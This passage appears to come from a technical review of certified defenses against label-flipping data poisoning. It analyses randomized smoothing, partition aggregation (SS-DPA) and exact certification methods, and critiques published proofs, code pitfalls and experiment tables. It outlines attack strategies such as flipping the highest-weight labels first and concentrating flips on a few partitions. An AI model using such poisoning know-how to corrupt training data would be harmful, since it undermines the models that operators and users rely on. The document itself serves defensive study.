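Let μ be the distribution of noisy labels before the attack and ρ the distribution after it, and set g = t*(½ − S). The last term is then F(t*), which equals log B, so

t* × (½ − E_ρ[S]) ≤ KL(ρ‖μ) + log B.

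If the attack's divergence is smaller than −log B, the right side is negative. The mean score after the attack must then still be above one half if t* is positive and below one half if t* is negative, so the program gives the same answer.

The published radius allows a divergence of at most −½ × log(4B(1 − B)). This is smaller than −log B whenever B is below 0.8, and the program certifies flips only when B is below 0.5. The published certificates are therefore valid for the rule the program runs, as long as the weights stay fixed. With more than two classes, the same argument applies to each pair, so the guarantee also covers the class with the highest mean score.

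These certificates are also smaller than necessary. Dividing −log B by the KL divergence from one flip gives a valid radius more than twice as large before rounding. The radius rises from 4 flips to 13 with B = 0.01 and q = 0.3, and from 65 to 131 with 200 copies of the five labels.

The mean score can be written directly in terms of the received labels. If A is the sum of the weights, the mean is

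q × A + (1 − 2q) × αᵀy.

The score αᵀy is linear in the labels, so sorting the weights gives the rule's exact radius. The attack Rosenfeld and colleagues used on their own defense, which first flips the labels with the largest effect on αᵀy, is therefore the best possible attack against this rule. They had warned that the attack might not be optimal, because the program uses a Chernoff bound in place of the true vote.

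When A is 1, the mean exceeds one half exactly when the ordinary score αᵀy does, so the program makes the same predictions as plain ridge regression with the same λ. Since q affects only the certificate, the operator can try several values of q for each test example and keep the largest radius. With the multi-class rule, q doesn't affect the predictions whatever the weights add up to, because the term q × A/(K − 1) is the same for every class and cancels.

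In the two-class version, the program predicts class 1 only if αᵀy is at least (½ − qA)/(1 − 2q), so a weight sum A below 1 raises the threshold above ½. For A = 0.95, the threshold is 0.54 at q = 0.3, 0.6 at q = 0.4 and 0.975 at q = 0.475. The ridge penalty tends to pull A below 1, and the printed formulas include no unpenalized constant to prevent this. With λ = 5 in the five-label example, each weight falls to 1/10 and the score to 0.4, so the program predicts class 0 even though four of the five labels are 1.

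Rosenfeld reports that accuracy on the ones and sevens falls as q rises, even with no attack. In the printed algorithm, q can affect a prediction only by moving this threshold or through a factor of 1 + q in λ. If the experiments followed the printed algorithm, much of the loss in accuracy probably came from the threshold. Replacing the threshold of ½ by A/2, in both the prediction and the Chernoff bound, would remove the threshold's effect and treat the two classes alike.

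### Implementation errors and their symptoms

Algorithm 1 as printed evaluates the Chernoff bound at the absolute value of t*, but for class 0 it should be evaluated at t* itself, which is negative. This error shows up in the output, because code that follows the printed line gives a bound above 1 and a radius of zero for every prediction of class 0. A quick test is to swap all the labels in the thousand-label example, which should change the prediction to class 0 and leave the radius at 65.

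If a programmer uses the two-class per-flip term when there are ten classes, the program at q = 0.1 certifies more than twice as many flips as the proof allows. The error isn't visible in the output, so the operator has to check the formula.

Rounding can make the computed radius infinite at any noise level. Ordinary floating-point numbers have about 16 digits, so when B is below roughly 10⁻¹⁶, the computer stores 1 − B as exactly 1, and the formula then takes the logarithm of zero. At q = 0.3 this affects every radius beyond 52 flips. Keeping B in logarithmic form and computing the radius from F(t*) avoids the problem.

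This problem is worse when q is small. At q = 10⁻⁴, certifying 75 flips with the KL bound requires a losing share of about 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, too small for an ordinary floating-point number. Rosenfeld and colleagues used a high-precision arithmetic library and found that below q = 10⁻⁴ the optimization soon required too much computation.

Newton's method can also fail there. At t = 0, the curvature F″ is q(1 − q) × Σ αᵢ², so the first step is very large when q is tiny. In the five-label example with q = 10⁻⁴, the minimum is near t = 44, but the first step from zero goes to about 15,000, where the computed curvature is zero and the next step divides by zero. Since F′ is increasing, the program can instead bracket its zero and use bisection. Ordinary precision is then enough if all the factors are in logarithmic form.

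F has no minimum if the weights are so small that no set of labels could bring the score up to one half. F then keeps falling as t goes to minus infinity. The prediction is class 0 whatever the labels are, so its true radius is unlimited.

Errors in the assumptions are harder to notice because the program runs normally and prints plausible radii. If the operator trains the feature network on the same labels that an attacker may have flipped, those flips change X and therefore α, and the certificate no longer covers them. The results may look better than they should, since such features separate the training classes unusually well. Learning the features from another data set avoids this problem, but the operator has to trust that data set. For their dog and fish photographs, Rosenfeld and colleagues used a network trained on ImageNet after removing every image labeled dog or fish.

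The penalty λ raises the same problem in the paper itself. Rosenfeld and colleagues set

λ = (1 + q) × (σ̂² × k/2n) × κ(XᵀX),

where κ is the condition number, which measures how nearly the features duplicate one another. The estimate σ̂² is the sum of the squared differences between the labels and an ordinary least-squares fit, divided by n − k. It therefore depends on the labels. If the learner recomputes λ whenever the labels change, an attacker who flips labels also changes λ and with it every weight, while the proof requires the weights to stay the same.

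The change in λ could be large. Suppose the squared difference averages 0.02 over the 13,007 images of ones and sevens, which gives a total of about 260. Flipping 500 labels that the model fits well would add roughly 500 to that total and nearly triple λ. This is an inference from the printed formulas, and it doesn't show that any published radius is wrong. A larger λ might leave a given prediction unchanged or make it more stable. But the proof doesn't cover the change, and only the experiment code could show how the researchers handled λ.

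An operator can avoid the question by fixing λ before looking at the labels, for instance by replacing σ̂² with ¼, the largest possible variance of a 0-or-1 label. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* instead tries several values of q and λ. This is safe only if the attacker cannot change the labels used to choose among those values.

An auditor can look for both problems by flipping the labels with the largest weights, up to the certified radius, and rerunning the whole procedure, including the feature training and the choice of λ. A changed prediction proves that the certificate doesn't cover the procedure in use, but an unchanged prediction is only weak evidence that it does, because a different set of flips might still change it.

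## Reading the experiments on smoothed classifiers

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested their algorithm on five data sets in 2020. Three have two classes: handwritten ones and sevens, photographs of dogs and fish (Dogfish), and positive and negative film reviews (IMDB). The other two, the full set of MNIST digits and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, have ten classes. For each data set, they tried several noise levels q and measured the certified accuracy at different numbers of label flips.

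A test example counts toward certified accuracy only if the prediction is correct and its certified radius is large enough. Clean accuracy, the share of correct predictions without an attack, shows how many examples fail because the prediction is wrong. If a classifier has a clean accuracy of 60% and a certified accuracy of 55% at 100 flips, a sharper proof could raise certified accuracy by at most five points, while better features might raise it by many more.

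A classifier that always predicts the same class is unaffected by label flips, and it is right about half the time with two equally common classes and a tenth of the time with ten. A smoothed classifier whose certified accuracy is below that level may still be useful, because a constant prediction gives no information about the input. But its certificates guarantee fewer correct predictions than the constant classifier would make.

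The same number of flips is a much larger share of a small training set than of a large one. At roughly equal shares, and with the best of the tested noise levels, the five data sets compare as follows:

| Data set | Training examples | Flips | Share of labels | Certified accuracy | Constant classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones and sevens | 13,007 | 100 | 0.77% | 89.2% | 50% |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 10 | 0.56% | 86.7% | 50% |
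| IMDB | 25,000 | 200 | 0.80% | 48.0% | 50% |
| Full MNIST | 60,000 | 500 | 0.83% | 20.1% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 400 | 0.80% | 12.0% | 10% |

The certificates are strong on the first two data sets. On the other three, an attacker can exceed what the method can usefully certify by flipping less than 1% of the labels.

### Ones and sevens

The program's clean accuracy on the 2,163 test images was 94.5% with q = 0.3 and the 50 features learned from the other eight digits. The undefended classifier, a convolutional network with all but its top layer frozen, reached 99.1%.

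| Flips | Share of labels | Undefended, after attack | q = 0.3 | q = 0.4 | q = 0.45 | q = 0.475 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 99.0% | 94.0% | 86.6% | 78.6% | 72.9% |
| 10 | 0.08% | 98.2% | 93.2% | 85.7% | 77.7% | 72.6% |
| 100 | 0.77% | 91.6% | 89.2% | 82.5% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| 500 | 3.8% | 46.7% | 74.7% | 71.5% | 70.0% | 68.7% |
| 1,000 | 7.7% | 15.0% | 57.3% | 62.8% | 65.6% | 66.7% |
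| 1,500 | 11.5% | 3.9% | 46.8% | 55.7% | 62.2% | 65.0% |
| 2,000 | 15.4% | 0.7% | 40.9% | 50.7% | 59.5% | 63.8% |

Up to 100 flips, the undefended classifier's accuracy is higher than every certified accuracy. Rosenfeld highlights the result with about 4% of the labels flipped, when the undefended classifier does worse than random guessing while the smoothed one keeps a certified accuracy of 75%.

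The certified figures are lower bounds on the smoothed classifier's accuracy under attack, and the undefended figures are upper bounds on the undefended classifier's accuracy. Subtracting the undefended figure from the certified one therefore gives the smallest advantage the smoothed classifier can have. At 1,000 flips this is 66.7 − 15.0 = 51.7 points. At 100 flips it is −2.4 points, so the undefended classifier may be slightly better there, or a stronger attack might reverse the order. These comparisons assume that the certificates are valid, which depends on how the experiments handled the ridge penalty λ.

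The 89.2% at 100 flips comes from a classifier with q = 0.3, and the 66.7% at 1,000 flips comes from one with q = 0.475. The q = 0.3 classifier gets 57.3% at 1,000 flips, and the q = 0.475 classifier gets 71.2% at 100. A curve that takes the best q at each radius therefore overstates the method's performance, since no single classifier achieves the whole curve. An operator can't choose q separately for each image here either, because q also moves the threshold for predicting class 1 in the two-class program.

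That threshold may explain why the curve for q = 0.475 is so flat. Its certified accuracy falls by only nine points between one flip and 2,000, and a constant classifier would produce a perfectly flat curve. If the ridge penalty makes the weights sum to less than 1, high noise pushes more images into the class coded 0 and makes those predictions very hard to change, so the classifier partly resembles a constant one. It can't be entirely constant, because 63.8% is more than either digit's share of the test set. But the paper doesn't split its results by digit, and the average could hide much weaker protection for one of them. In a loan model, the same pattern could mean that nearly all refusals have large certificates and few approvals do.

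Rosenfeld and colleagues also ran the program without the ridge penalty. Clean accuracy rose to almost 100%, but certified accuracy was much lower at nearly all radii. In their explanation, the unpenalized fit is too sensitive to noisy labels, which leaves the majority vote with a smaller margin. The penalty shrinks the weights, so each flip moves the score less. The high clean accuracy without the penalty also fits the threshold explanation, because an unpenalized fit would normally keep the sum of the weights close to 1.

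### Dogs and fish

Dogfish has 900 training images and 300 test images of each class. The features came from ResNet-50, a standard image network. Principal component analysis then reduced their number by keeping only the directions in which the data vary most.

| Flips | Share of labels | Undefended, after attack | q = 0.0001 | q = 0.001 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 93.7% | 89.5% | 89.5% | 88.0% | 93.7% |
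| 10 | 0.56% | 29.3% | 86.7% | 85.5% | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| 25 | 1.4% | 0.5% | 80.8% | 79.7% | 75.8% | 70.3% |
| 50 | 2.8% | 0% | 71.5% | 69.7% | 66.2% | 55.7% |
| 75 | 4.2% | 0% | 62.3% | 59.2% | 52.8% | 43.5% |
| 100 | 5.6% | 0% | 51.7% | 47.5% | 42.5% | 32.0% |
| 150 | 8.3% | 0% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 23.7% | 15.8% |

In the paper's main result, an attack that flips 23 labels (1.3% of them) can change more than 99% of the undefended classifier's predictions, while the smoothed classifier with q = 0.0001 has a certified accuracy of 81.3% against the same number of flips. It takes more than 100 flips for each test image to bring the certified accuracy below 50%.

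This large gap can't be attributed to smoothing alone, because the two classifiers use different features. As far as the paper shows, Rosenfeld and colleagues kept dogs and fish out of the training data only for the smoothed classifier's ResNet-50. The undefended classifier uses a pretrained Inception network, another standard model, and the paper doesn't mention removing anything from that network's training data. The last step also differs, with logistic regression for the undefended classifier and least squares with a ridge penalty for the smoothed one.

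The noise probably contributes nothing to the robustness. At q = 0.0001 the program's threshold is practically one half, so it makes the same predictions as ordinary ridge regression with the same features and penalty, which would resist the same attacks just as well. Smoothing adds a proof of how many flips the predictions can withstand. Measuring what the ridge penalty or the features contribute would have required changing one of them at a time and attacking each version.

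Rosenfeld and colleagues also tested cruder features on Dogfish, which gives some idea of how much the features matter. The dataset is too small to train a deep network without labels, so they learned simple patterns from patches of 16 by 16 pixels instead. Certified accuracy was lower than with the ResNet features, though they still call it reasonable.

The table's certified accuracy of 93.67% for q = 0.05 at a single flip looks wrong. It is identical to the undefended figure and breaks the pattern in the rest of the table, where less noise does at least as well. Both classifiers may have happened to get 562 of the 600 images right, but a copying error seems more likely.

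The size of the test set also limits how finely one can compare the columns. Each certificate covers one image and has no sampling error, but the share of images with a certificate does have sampling error as an estimate of how the classifier would do on new images. With 600 test images, a figure near 80% has a margin of error of about three points. For the ones and sevens, a figure near 90% has a margin of about 1.3 points.

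### Ten digits and ten kinds of object

The full MNIST set has 60,000 training images. Here the program could not borrow features from other digits, so Rosenfeld and colleagues used independent component analysis, which separates images into statistically independent parts without looking at the labels, and kept 30 components. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 they used SimCLR, a method that trains a network to recognize altered copies of the same image, and reduced its output to 128 features. This table gives the certified accuracy on both:

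| Flips | MNIST, q = 0.0125 | MNIST, q = 0.025 | MNIST, q = 0.05 | CIFAR-10, q = 0.012 | CIFAR-10, q = 0.025 | CIFAR-10, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.9% | 57.1% | 55.0% | 71.8% | 70.7% | 70.4% |
| 10 | 56.9% | 57.0% | 54.9% | 71.6% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| 100 | 52.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% | 62.3% | 59.5% | 53.8% |
| 200 | 42.9% | 40.4% | 41.6% | 44.9% | 40.5% | 30.2% |
| 300 | 33.3% | 30.0% | 34.0% | 25.2% | 18.7% | 9.8% |
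| 400 | 24.5% | 21.0% | 26.3% | 12.0% | 5.5% | 2.1% |

The program did worse on MNIST, although MNIST is normally the easier of the two datasets. Levine and Feizi, who present a rival method in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), point out that the program's clean accuracy on MNIST is below 60% and that it can't certify the correct class for most images at 200 flips. The low accuracy is the more serious problem. At q = 0.0125, more than nine tenths of the images correctly certified at one flip are still correctly certified at 100, so the correct predictions are fairly stable. But too few predictions are correct, and no improvement to the proof would change that. The ridge penalty made little difference in the ten-class experiments, possibly because the formula for λ estimated the label noise poorly.

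On CIFAR-10, the paper's text reports a certified accuracy of 50% at 175 flips and better than 10% up to 427 flips (0.85% of the labels) for q = 0.12, which is almost certainly a typo for q = 0.012. The results table doesn't include q = 0.12, and its entries for q = 0.012 fit the reported numbers. Linear interpolation between the entries for 100 and 200 flips gives 49% at 175 flips for q = 0.012, but only 36% for q = 0.1. At 400 flips, q = 0.012 is also the only noise level still above 10%. Repeating the experiment with q = 0.12 should therefore give much smaller certificates, which wouldn't mean that the code is faulty.

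The median of 175 flips has become a benchmark for later methods, which certify more, but not all papers compute this median the same way. Levine and Feizi report the number of flips at which half of all test images still have a correct certificate. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* uses half of the correctly classified images. On CIFAR-10, about 72% of predictions are correct, so the second median is the number of flips at which certified accuracy falls to 36%. For the same smoothed classifier, that is about 245 flips instead of 175. A reader who compares the two kinds of median could mistake this difference for progress.

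Rosenfeld and colleagues didn't attack an undefended classifier on either ten-class data set or on IMDB. Their results on these data sets show how much the method can certify, but not how much an operator would gain by using it.

### Film reviews

IMDB has 25,000 training reviews and 25,000 test reviews. Each word has a vector, a list of numbers that a separate model learned from news articles, and a review's features are the average of its words' vectors. Most words in a review have nothing to do with whether the writer liked the film, so these features are noisy. Clean accuracy was 79.1% at q = 0.01 and 79.0% at q = 0.1.

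| Flips | Share of labels | q = 0.01 | q = 0.025 | q = 0.05 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 62.7% | 63.6% | 58.8% | 75.9% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 59.8% | 61.5% | 53.4% | 70.3% |
| 25 | 0.1% | 58.8% | 59.4% | 50.4% | 64.7% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 56.9% | 55.9% | 46.6% | 58.1% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 53.9% | 51.0% | 41.6% | 47.9% |
| 200 | 0.8% | 48.0% | 44.1% | 32.1% | 32.6% |
| 300 | 1.2% | 44.1% | 32.9% | 25.2% | 21.4% |

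The table doesn't support the text's claim that less noise gave higher certified accuracy on this data set. The highest noise level, q = 0.1, did best up to 50 flips, and q = 0.01 became the best only at 100. By 200 flips, certified accuracy at every noise level was below the 50% that a constant classifier gets.

The four columns also may not all cover the whole test set. The paper prints these figures to four decimal places, and all seven for q = 0.01 match fractions with a denominator of 102. The first, 0.6275, is 64/102, and the next, 0.5980, is 61/102. The figures for q = 0.025 and q = 0.05 all match fractions with denominators of 143 and 262, respectively. This would be very unlikely if the researchers had divided by 25,000. They probably computed these columns on a small number of reviews, although the paper doesn't say so.

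If that is right, the figures for q = 0.01 have a margin of error of nearly ten points. The six-point lead over q = 0.1 at 100 flips could easily be chance. The 15-point lead at 200 flips is too large to be chance, provided the 102 reviews were a random sample. An operator who wants to certify a text classifier should treat these numbers as a rough indication and run the program on their own data.

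### Attacking the smoothed classifier

Rosenfeld and colleagues also attacked their own classifier on the ones and sevens and on Dogfish, flipping the labels with the largest effect on the score first. On the ones and sevens, accuracy after the attack was less than ten percentage points above the certified accuracy, and the gap shrank as q fell. The two accuracies were also close on Dogfish, where the attack succeeded about equally often at every noise level. The researchers attribute the gap to the Chernoff bound and expect the true robustness to be closer to the accuracy after the attack.

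The equal success rates on Dogfish make sense if q barely affects the predictions. The small gap on the ones and sevens is harder to explain. As long as the weights stay fixed, a prediction's true radius is at least twice its published radius. At q = 0.3, 74.7% of the test images have a correct prediction with a published radius of at least 500. Accuracy should therefore be at least 74.7% after any attack with 1,000 flips. The certified accuracy at 1,000 flips is 57.3%, so the gap should be at least 17 points.

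Perhaps the reported comparison covers only smaller attacks, for which the expected gap is narrower. Or the program may have recomputed λ, and with it the weights, after the attack changed the labels. An operator whose program recomputes λ shouldn't rely on the doubled radius until they have checked this second explanation.

### Choosing the noise level

The noise levels that worked best were between 0.3 and 0.475 for the ones and sevens, 0.012 for CIFAR-10 and only 0.0001 for Dogfish. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest using less noise to smooth classifiers whose predictions change more easily when labels are flipped, because high noise reduces such a classifier's vote almost to chance.

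The experiments only weakly support this as a rule for choosing q. The researchers measured fragility with attacks on two data sets. Their tables include no noise level below 0.3 for the ones and sevens and none above 0.1 for any other data, so they can't show whether low noise would also have worked well on the sturdier data. The results for full MNIST don't follow a simple pattern either, since the lowest of the three noise levels did best at 100 and 200 flips and the highest did best from 300 flips on.

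For the program's linear rule, lower noise can certify more flips even when a prediction is very hard to change. In the earlier example with 800 labels of 1 and 200 of 0, an attacker needs about 300 flips. The published formula certifies none at q = 0.475, 46 at q = 0.3, 65 at q = 0.1, 95 at q = 0.01 and 121 at q = 0.0001. With fixed weights that add up to 1, the formula can never certify more than half the flips an attack needs, and it approaches that limit as q shrinks.

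An operator can therefore try very low noise on any data set, however robust the classifier seems, if the program avoids the rounding problems that such noise causes. If high noise still gives larger radii in a two-class problem, as it did for the ones and sevens beyond 500 flips, the shifted threshold is the first thing to check.

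## Choosing between smoothing, partitioning and exact methods

A few months after the smoothed classifier appeared, Levine and Feizi proposed a different defense against label flips, called semi-supervised deep partition aggregation (SS-DPA). It divides the labels among many models, so each flip can affect only one model. SS-DPA certified more flips than smoothing on all three data sets that both papers tested. Researchers have since found exact certificates for some learners, including the ridge regression that Rosenfeld and colleagues smoothed.

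### One flip, one vote

SS-DPA works in four steps:

1. Learn features from all the training inputs without using any labels.
2. Sort the inputs by their content, for example by pixel values, and deal them out in turn to k partitions.
3. Train one model on each partition, using the shared features and only the labels in that partition.
4. Return the class with the most votes. If two classes tie, return the one with the lower number.

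The sorting ignores the labels, so flipping one label can change only one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up. The certified radius is therefore the gap between their vote counts, minus one if the runner-up would win a tie, divided by two and rounded down.

Suppose 1,000 models vote on a photograph, with 760 votes for cat, 130 for dog and the rest spread over other classes. The gap is 630. After 315 flips the vote could be 445 to 445, and cat would still win the tie because it comes before dog in the class numbering. One more flip could change the answer, so the certified radius is 315. If dog came first, the radius would be 314.

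The proof allows any kind of model, including deep networks, but training must be deterministic. Levine and Feizi fix the order of the examples and the random seed for each partition. Their theorem also assumes that no input occurs twice in the training set. A spam filter's training set may contain thousands of copies of one message, and the operator would have to merge them first in a way that doesn't depend on their labels.

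The following table gives their results, including those on a set of German road signs with 43 classes. The last column gives the number of flips at which half of all test images still have a correct certificate.

| Data set | Models | Labels per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 80.8% | 95.6% | 485 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 |
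| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |
| Road signs | 400 | 98 | 83.6% | 95.8% | 176 |

With partitioning, the certified radius can't exceed half the number of models. With 50 and 250 models on CIFAR-10, the median radius is at this limit or one flip below it, so adding models raises the median. Adding models also leaves fewer labels for each. On MNIST, a model with 20 labels is right 58% of the time, but the vote of 3,000 such models is right 94% of the time. Training the 1,000 models for CIFAR-10 takes about five and a half hours on one graphics processor, not counting time spent on the features, and an operator can train them in parallel.

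Bagging, an older way to build an ensemble, trains each model on its own random sample of the data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes it as related to partition aggregation and notes that its bounds are probabilistic. Levine and Feizi calculated that label flips can reach only slightly more models under a fixed partition. If each model received 50 of 60,000 labels at random, 200 flips would reach 15.4% of the models on average. With 1,200 separate partitions, they can reach at most 16.7%, and the certificate has no sampling error.

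### How much of the lead comes from partitioning

On CIFAR-10, the median certificate covers 392 label flips for SS-DPA and 175 for the smoothed classifier. Both use SimCLR features, but without an attack SS-DPA's vote of 1,000 models is right 89% of the time and the smoothed classifier only about 72%, so part of SS-DPA's lead comes from its higher accuracy. The lead is smaller but remains when only correct predictions are counted. SS-DPA still certifies 56% of its correct predictions at 392 flips, while the smoothed classifier falls to that share at about 223.

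Much of SS-DPA's remaining lead comes from the loose proof for smoothing. With fixed weights, the true radius of a smoothed prediction is at least twice the published one. Predictions for half of all test images would then stay correct under 350 flips, and SS-DPA's lead would be at most 42 flips. The MNIST comparison is even less informative about the two proofs, because the smoothed classifier used much cruder features there.

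SS-DPA's most striking result is on the ones and sevens. Levine and Feizi first split the 13,007 training images into two clusters without using the labels, then put each label in its own partition. The single label in a partition only determines which cluster is which digit. If the labeled image is a one, the model classifies every image in that cluster as a one and every image in the other as a seven. The models' combined vote is correct on 95.5% of test images, and flipping any 5,952 labels (45.8%) changes none of those correct predictions. The smoothed classifier's best certified accuracy at 2,000 flips was 63.8%.

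That radius implies a vote of 12,456 to 551. It is also exact, because each flipped label moves one vote. But the result depends on the images forming two clusters that match the two digits. The labels are only used to decide which cluster is which digit, so an attacker has to flip nearly half of them to reverse the assignment. Loan applicants who repay probably don't separate so neatly from those who default, so a lender using this method would get large certificates for poor predictions.

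### Sorting the flips

Smoothing and SS-DPA treat the model as a black box, since their proofs use only its votes. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues also use the model's formula. Their basic method applies whenever the score is linear in the labels.

Let the two labels be +1 and −1, and let the prediction be the sign of the score w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ, where the weights don't depend on the labels. The contribution aᵢ of a training example is wᵢyᵢ, with the sign reversed if the score is negative, so that a positive contribution supports the current prediction. Let S be the sum of all contributions. Flipping one label turns aᵢ into −aᵢ and lowers the sum by 2aᵢ, so a set of flips changes the prediction when the original contributions of the flipped examples add up to more than S/2.

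The program sorts the contributions from largest to smallest and adds them up until the total passes S/2. The number of contributions added, m, is the size of the smallest successful attack, so the certified radius is m − 1. No smaller set can work, because the sum of any j contributions is at most the sum of the j largest.

In the example with five identical training examples, four labels contribute +0.2 each and one contributes −0.2, so S is 0.6. To change the prediction, an attacker must flip labels whose contributions total more than 0.3. One flip gives at most 0.2 and two give up to 0.4, so m is 2 and the radius is 1. The direct calculation for the smoothed learner at q = 0.1 gives the same radius, but the learner here is ridge regression with no penalty and no noise.

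With more than two classes, each class has its own score, and the program measures the gap between the winning score and each of the others. Suppose it compares a winning 3 with an 8, and a training image has a weight of 0.02. If the image's label is 3, changing it to 8 narrows the gap by 0.04, because one score falls and the other rises. If its label is 5, changing it to 8 narrows the gap by only 0.02. The program sorts these reductions, counts how many it needs to close the gap, and repeats this for every other class, taking the smallest count as m.

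A third class might take the lead before the 8 overtakes the 3, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that this doesn't affect the result. If it does take the lead, the prediction has already changed, and the count for that class is no larger than the count for the 8. For K classes and n labels, the whole calculation takes time proportional to K × n × log n.

Ridge regression, the base learner of 2020, has a score of this kind as long as the penalty λ is fixed in advance. An operator can therefore certify it exactly without adding noise to anything. (With labels of 0 and 1 and a threshold of one half, the distance from the score to the threshold takes the place of S/2.)

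### What smoothing still adds

For ridge regression, smoothing adds almost nothing. At low noise it gives the same predictions, and its published formula certifies at most half as many flips as sorting does.

Smoothing is not limited to ridge regression. The theorem holds for any learner, including deep networks, for which nobody can sort the flips. Averaging over noisy labels might itself make those learners' predictions harder to change. But the operator still needs a lower bound on the vote share. Rosenfeld and colleagues can calculate one because they simplify the score to be linear in the labels, which also makes sorting work. For other learners the operator has to sample, which certifies only small budgets.

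SS-DPA also accepts any deterministic learner, and it certifies hundreds of flips with 1,000 short trainings. Smoothing's remaining advantage is that each model trains on the whole data set, which matters when there are too few labels to divide. The Dogfish data set, for example, has 1,800 labels. With ten labels per model, SS-DPA would have 180 models and could certify at most 90 flips, whereas the smoothed classifier still had a certified accuracy of 51.7% at 100 flips. Exact ridge regression would also train on all the labels together, so this example is more an argument against partitioning than for smoothing.

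### Exact certificates for very wide networks

A support vector machine also adds up training labels, each multiplied by the similarity of its example to the test example and by a weight between 0 and a limit C. But these weights usually depend on the labels, so each flip changes the effect of the others and sorting no longer finds the best attack. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) solves this harder problem with a method called LabelCert.

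LabelCert expresses training as equations that the trained weights must satisfy. It represents each label as a binary variable and allows at most r of them to differ from the received labels. Some of the equations multiply two unknowns, but one of the two always has only two possible values, so LabelCert can rewrite each product exactly as linear constraints. A solver searches for the labels and weights that give the current prediction its lowest score. If that score is still positive, flipping r or fewer labels cannot change the prediction.

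The number of these products grows with the square of the number of labels, so the 13,007 ones and sevens would require about 169 million. Mohgaonkar and colleagues consider LabelCert practical only up to a few hundred labels.

The method applies to neural networks through the neural tangent kernel, a measure of similarity between two inputs. The kernel compares how the network's output for each input would respond to small changes in its parameters, averaged over random starting values. An infinitely wide network trained with the usual support vector loss makes the same predictions as a support vector machine with this kernel.

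An exact certificate lets researchers compare architectures without the risk that a model looks fragile only because the bound is loose. Sabanayagam and colleagues compared two graph networks, which classify the members of a network using their connections. On the Karate Club, a small social network, flipping a single training label could reduce one model's accuracy by 50%. Removing that model's nonlinear activation function made it much more robust. They also certified the whole test set at once, by calculating how many predictions a single poisoned training set can break. On every data set they tried, the damage leveled off for most architectures over a middle range of budgets.

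### Making the support vector machine sortable

Mohgaonkar and colleagues found a shortcut, ScaLabelCert. For each training example, it sums the absolute values of the example's similarities to all the training examples, then takes the largest of these sums. If C times that sum is at most 1, every weight equals C whatever the labels are. This is because a support vector machine gives an example a weight below C only if it already fits that example with a margin of at least 1, and with such a small C no score can exceed 1. The prediction is then a vote in which each training label is weighted by its example's similarity to the test example, and the program can sort the votes.

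With 50,000 images and similarities around 1, C could be at most about 0.00002. Mohgaonkar and colleagues themselves interpret the regularized neural network in this certificate as a weighted nearest-neighbor classifier. They report that its accuracy stays competitive on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in each class. But if 99% of a lender's records are repaid loans and all similarities are positive, the repaid loans could easily outvote the defaults for every applicant.

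On CIFAR-10, a single classifier of this kind has nonzero certified accuracy up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. SS-DPA with 1,000 models can, by construction, certify at most 500 flips.

The certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. If a network's narrowest layer has w units, its scores differ from the kernel machine's by at most a constant times ln(w)/√w, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in w. The constant may be large; without it, the bound is 0.09 for 10,000 units and 0.014 for a million. An operator who wants a proof can avoid this error by making predictions with the kernel machine itself.

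This is fairly easy for CIFAR-10, because the network that Mohgaonkar and colleagues certify has one hidden layer, no nonlinear activation, and SimCLR features as its input. Its tangent kernel is therefore a multiple of the inner product of two feature vectors, plus a constant if the network has bias terms. Kernel regression with that kernel is ridge regression on the SimCLR features, which is essentially the learner that Rosenfeld and colleagues used in 2020.

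Mohgaonkar and colleagues found the table of similarities for all 50,000 images too demanding to compute, and ran kernel regression unpartitioned only on the ones and sevens. But the ridge formula gives the same weights from a matrix with one row and one column per feature. An exact certificate for a single ridge regression on all of CIFAR-10 should therefore take little compute. Its median would be the most useful figure to compare with SS-DPA's 392.

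### When a model takes more than one flip to turn

SS-DPA assumes that one flipped label is enough to change any model's vote. That is realistic for a model trained on one label, but not for one trained on thousands. EnsembleCert, from the same 2026 paper, calculates how many flips each model would need to vote for each class. It then finds the smallest total number of flips that would change enough votes to change the ensemble's prediction.

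Suppose ten models split seven to three for spam, and spam wins ties. SS-DPA certifies two flips. If the three spam votes that are easiest to change require 20, 22 and 25 flips, an attacker needs 67, so the radius is 66. With more than two classes, the attacker can change a vote for the winner into a vote for the rival, which narrows the gap by two, or into a vote for a third class, which narrows it by one but may take fewer flips. The program solves this as a knapsack problem, in time that grows with the square of the number of models. Here it has only lower and upper bounds on the flips needed to change each vote, but in the experiments these gave nearly the same ensemble certificates.

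The earlier example with 800 labels of 1 and 200 of 0 shows what partitioning itself does to the radius. Each model predicts the majority label in its partition, every partition has four labels of 1 for each 0 where its size allows, and ties go to class 1:

| Models | Labels per model | Certified by SS-DPA | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 5 | 185 |
| 100 | 10 | 50 | 203 |
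| 1,000 | 1 | 300 | 300 |

With ten models, the attacker flips 31 labels in each of six partitions and ignores the other four, which isn't possible against a single model. Gerrymandering works the same way, since a minority of voters can win by concentrating on just over half the districts.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues observed the same effect on real data, where single models had considerably higher certified accuracy than ensembles of the same kind of model. On the ones and sevens, a single kernel regression model still had close to 80% certified accuracy at the number of flips where the best kernel regression ensemble, which had ten models, had fallen to zero.

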